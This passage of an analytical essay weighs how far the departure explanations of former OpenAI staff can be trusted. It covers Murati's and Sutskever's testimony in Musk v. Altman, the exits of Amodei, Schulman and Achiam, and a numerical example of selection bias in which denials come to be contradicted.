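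Her testimony provides little evidence of why she left. She told the court that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they were removing him, because she feared the company would fall apart. She then worked under him for another ten months, until September 2024. Harrison Dupré counts her exit as one of a chain of departures set off by Altman's return. That may be right, but she stayed for those months despite having distrusted him in 2023, and she could have left for several reasons, including the company she went on to found.

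### One source for two accounts

Sutskever got much of his evidence from Murati, so their testimonies are not fully independent, though they seem to confirm each other. He said in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he "fully believed" what she told him. Every screenshot in the memo's section on the deployment safety board came from her.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked how much of this he had checked. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but he realised in hindsight that he hadn't known. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati is therefore the only direct witness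 to what Altman said about the review.

Their accounts are also hard to reconcile on one point. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", whereas she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. Perhaps she was willing to discuss the idea but never supported it, or changed her mind when she saw the company falling apart. Either would be easy to misremember after more than two years.

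Altman took the stand on 12 May and defended his honesty, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Molo asked him whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

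The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge then dismissed the case, according to Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Because the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had lied to anyone, the verdict neither confirms nor refutes Murati's and Sutskever's testimony. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

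### Amodei's departure in 2020

The exit of Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, also looked friendly at first. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and said it supported the move. The project became Anthropic.

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said he had disagreed with OpenAI over how to make deals and sell AI products with enough caution and honesty. He denied that he had left because of the company's deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling such products. He thought it more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to keep arguing against someone else's.

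Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. In his deposition, he said his overall sense was that the conditions were unfair, though he did not know them precisely.

Both versions may be accurate. A researcher might want control of the research because he thinks his colleagues are careless about dangerous technology, or merely because he is ambitious. Both men also have an interest in how people see the episode. Anthropic recruits staff and wins customers partly on its reputation for caution, so it benefits if people believe its founders left on principle. Sutskever was on the other side of the quarrel, as shown by the memo's heading, "Dario versus Greg, Ilya".

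OpenAI's announcement was accurate, since Amodei and his colleagues did start a new research project, but it left out the disagreement that Amodei later described in interviews. This case gives some reason to be suspicious of friendly company announcements, but it is not an example of a false denial, because the announcement did not rule out a dispute.

### Schulman's denial after the trial

In August 2024 John Schulman denied that he was leaving over a lack of support for alignment research. His denial was far more specific than Sutskever's praise or OpenAI's announcement about Amodei.

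He could have revised this in February 2025, when he announced that he had left Anthropic, but his post did not mention OpenAI. By then he was on his way to Murati's start-up, where a complaint about Altman would have surprised few people. His silence six months later proves little, because few people use one farewell to correct another, though a researcher with a strong grievance might have been tempted to.

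The trial then revealed much of OpenAI's internal history. Schulman's denial can be true even if all of Murati's testimony is true, because his denial did not cover launch reviews or Altman's honesty.

About two months before Schulman left, Hinton claimed that Altman did not want to spend much on safety. That claim is relevant to Schulman's denial, but Schulman is the better witness on this question because he ran alignment science at OpenAI, while Hinton was watching from outside. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power remains the best evidence against Schulman's denial. Leike's knowledge was equally direct, though he had left in May.

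Schulman's denial therefore still stands, but it has not been rigorously tested. Musk's lawyers were trying to prove that OpenAI had betrayed a charity, so they had little reason to examine the alignment team's budget for summer 2024.

### Achiam's testimony for OpenAI

Joshua Achiam testified for OpenAI on 13 May 2026, eight weeks before he announced he was leaving. He described the February 2018 staff meeting where Musk called him a jackass. According to The American Bazaar (2026), 50 to 60 employees attended.

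He must have been thinking about leaving around the time he testified, because he wrote in July that the idea had been on his mind for a long time. He was evidently still willing to help the company in court. OpenAI's lawyers also let Musk's lawyers cross-examine him under oath, only three months after the company had disbanded his mission alignment team. If they had expected him to complain about how OpenAI handled safety, they would probably have left him out, even though he was the person Musk had insulted.

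All this only slightly supports his statement that he had no particular reason for leaving, because he testified about Musk in 2018 rather than OpenAI in 2026. Someone who had lost faith in OpenAI could have given the same testimony just as sincerely. He also had a financial interest in the outcome. Lopatto (2026), who covered the cross-examination, reports that he held millions of dollars in OpenAI shares and had sold others for more than $10 million.

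Achiam's farewell post sounds cheerful, as 莊閔棻 (2026) summarises it in the Chinese report *OpenAI再失一名元老*. He wrote that when he joined, computers could neither talk nor think, and that he now had a two-year-old son and computers that could solve hard scientific problems. He looked forward to a peaceful and prosperous world and signed off with a line about safe AGI. Sutskever's farewell was cheerful too, so the tone is weak evidence of why Achiam left. Achiam's last day was 24 July 2026. Sutskever's memo took almost two years to come out in sworn testimony, so a few quiet months after Achiam's exit are weak evidence too.

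Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, saying that he would work on AI policy outside the industry. According to 莊閔棻, he and Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, later founded a nonprofit that urges AI labs to meet strict safety standards. Because he did what he said he would do, it is more likely that his explanation was sincere, though he would probably have done the same if he had been hiding a quarrel with his bosses.

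### Why true denials leave fewer traces

A single document can contradict a denial, but it is hard to imagine one that could prove it. If Dana, the invented researcher who lost an argument over testing, had denied any dispute, one leaked email could show that she was wrong. If there had been no dispute, there would be no such email, and nobody would report its absence. Newspapers are also unlikely to check whether Dave Willner, who left OpenAI in 2023, did teach his children to swim.

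Courts also hear from an unusual selection of people. One day in May, the jury in Musk v. Altman heard a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, a director who had voted to fire Altman, and an expert on nonprofits. All three suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyers had no reason to call a safety researcher who had left contented. OpenAI's lawyers might have had a reason, but current staff could defend the company just as well.

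An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort the picture. Suppose 200 safety researchers deny leaving over a dispute, and 150 of the denials are true and 50 are false. Over the next few years, evidence emerges against 10 of the false denials, and a journalist happens to confirm 3 of the true ones.

Someone who relies on the press will then know of later statements about 13 of the denials. Of these 13, 10 (77%) will have turned out to be false, compared with 25% of all the denials. Of the other 187, 40 (21%) are false, so a denial that nobody has contradicted is slightly more credible than it was when it first appeared.

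The more likely a false denial was to come out, the more credible a denial is if nothing has contradicted it. The second row of the table shows the case where 30 of the 50 false denials come out, perhaps because of a big lawsuit.

| False denials that come to light | False share of denials with a sequel | False share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 10 of 13 (77%) | 40 of 187 (21%) |
| 30 of 50 | 30 of 33 (91%) | 20 of 167 (12%) |

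A denial looks more credible if it survives a more thorough search, though such a search also makes the famous cases look worse. Schulman's denial probably belongs nearer the first row, because the lawyers in the lawsuit examined OpenAI closely but asked about other things.

The example is also too simple, because it works only if people can recognise a contradiction. Sutskever's memo proves only that he had a conflict with Altman some months before he left, but many readers will take it as proof that he lied about his reasons for leaving. Errors like that lead people to count true explanations as false.

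### What can distort a later account

Most of the former OpenAI leaders who have described their exits now run companies that compete with it. Amodei runs Anthropic, Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025. Sutskever said under oath that he left because he had a big new vision. That may well be true, but it is also a convenient reason for him to give, because it lets him tell investors that he has such a vision.

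But Sutskever also had financial reasons to favour OpenAI. He told the court that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November. Musk was asking for $150 billion in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman, so a victory for Musk could have cost Sutskever a great deal. Sutskever also said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, though he wasn't sure. His criticism of Altman is more credible because it ran against his financial interest. The same interest is a reason to discount what he said in the company's favour, such as his remark that its mission "is larger than the structure", quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

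An oath makes testimony more reliable, but mainly about facts that someone could check. A witness who denied writing the memo would risk prosecution for perjury because the lawyers had a copy, but nobody could easily prove that he had lied about his main reason for resigning. Lawyers also choose their questions to win a case. Molo wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, and Eddy wanted to show that Sutskever had relied on gossip. Neither had much reason to ask what outsiders would most like to know about Sutskever's exit, which is whether he would have stayed at OpenAI if Altman had gone.

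Later accounts also depend on memory, which can be unreliable. When Molo suggested that Sutskever had resigned in May 2024, Sutskever said he didn't remember, but that it sounded about right. Musk and Achiam disagree about a remark from 2018. Musk testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", while Achiam told the court, "This was not friendly." People are probably even less reliable about their own past motives, because they know how things turned out. A researcher who left for a better job in 2024 and was horrified by the Hugging Face attack in 2026 may come to believe that she had expected it.

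Sutskever's 2023 memo is better evidence of what he thought of Altman at the time than anything he said about it in court, because he wrote it before he had a rival company to promote or a lawsuit to testify in. An email from spring 2024 in which he told a friend why he was leaving would be equally valuable evidence about his exit.
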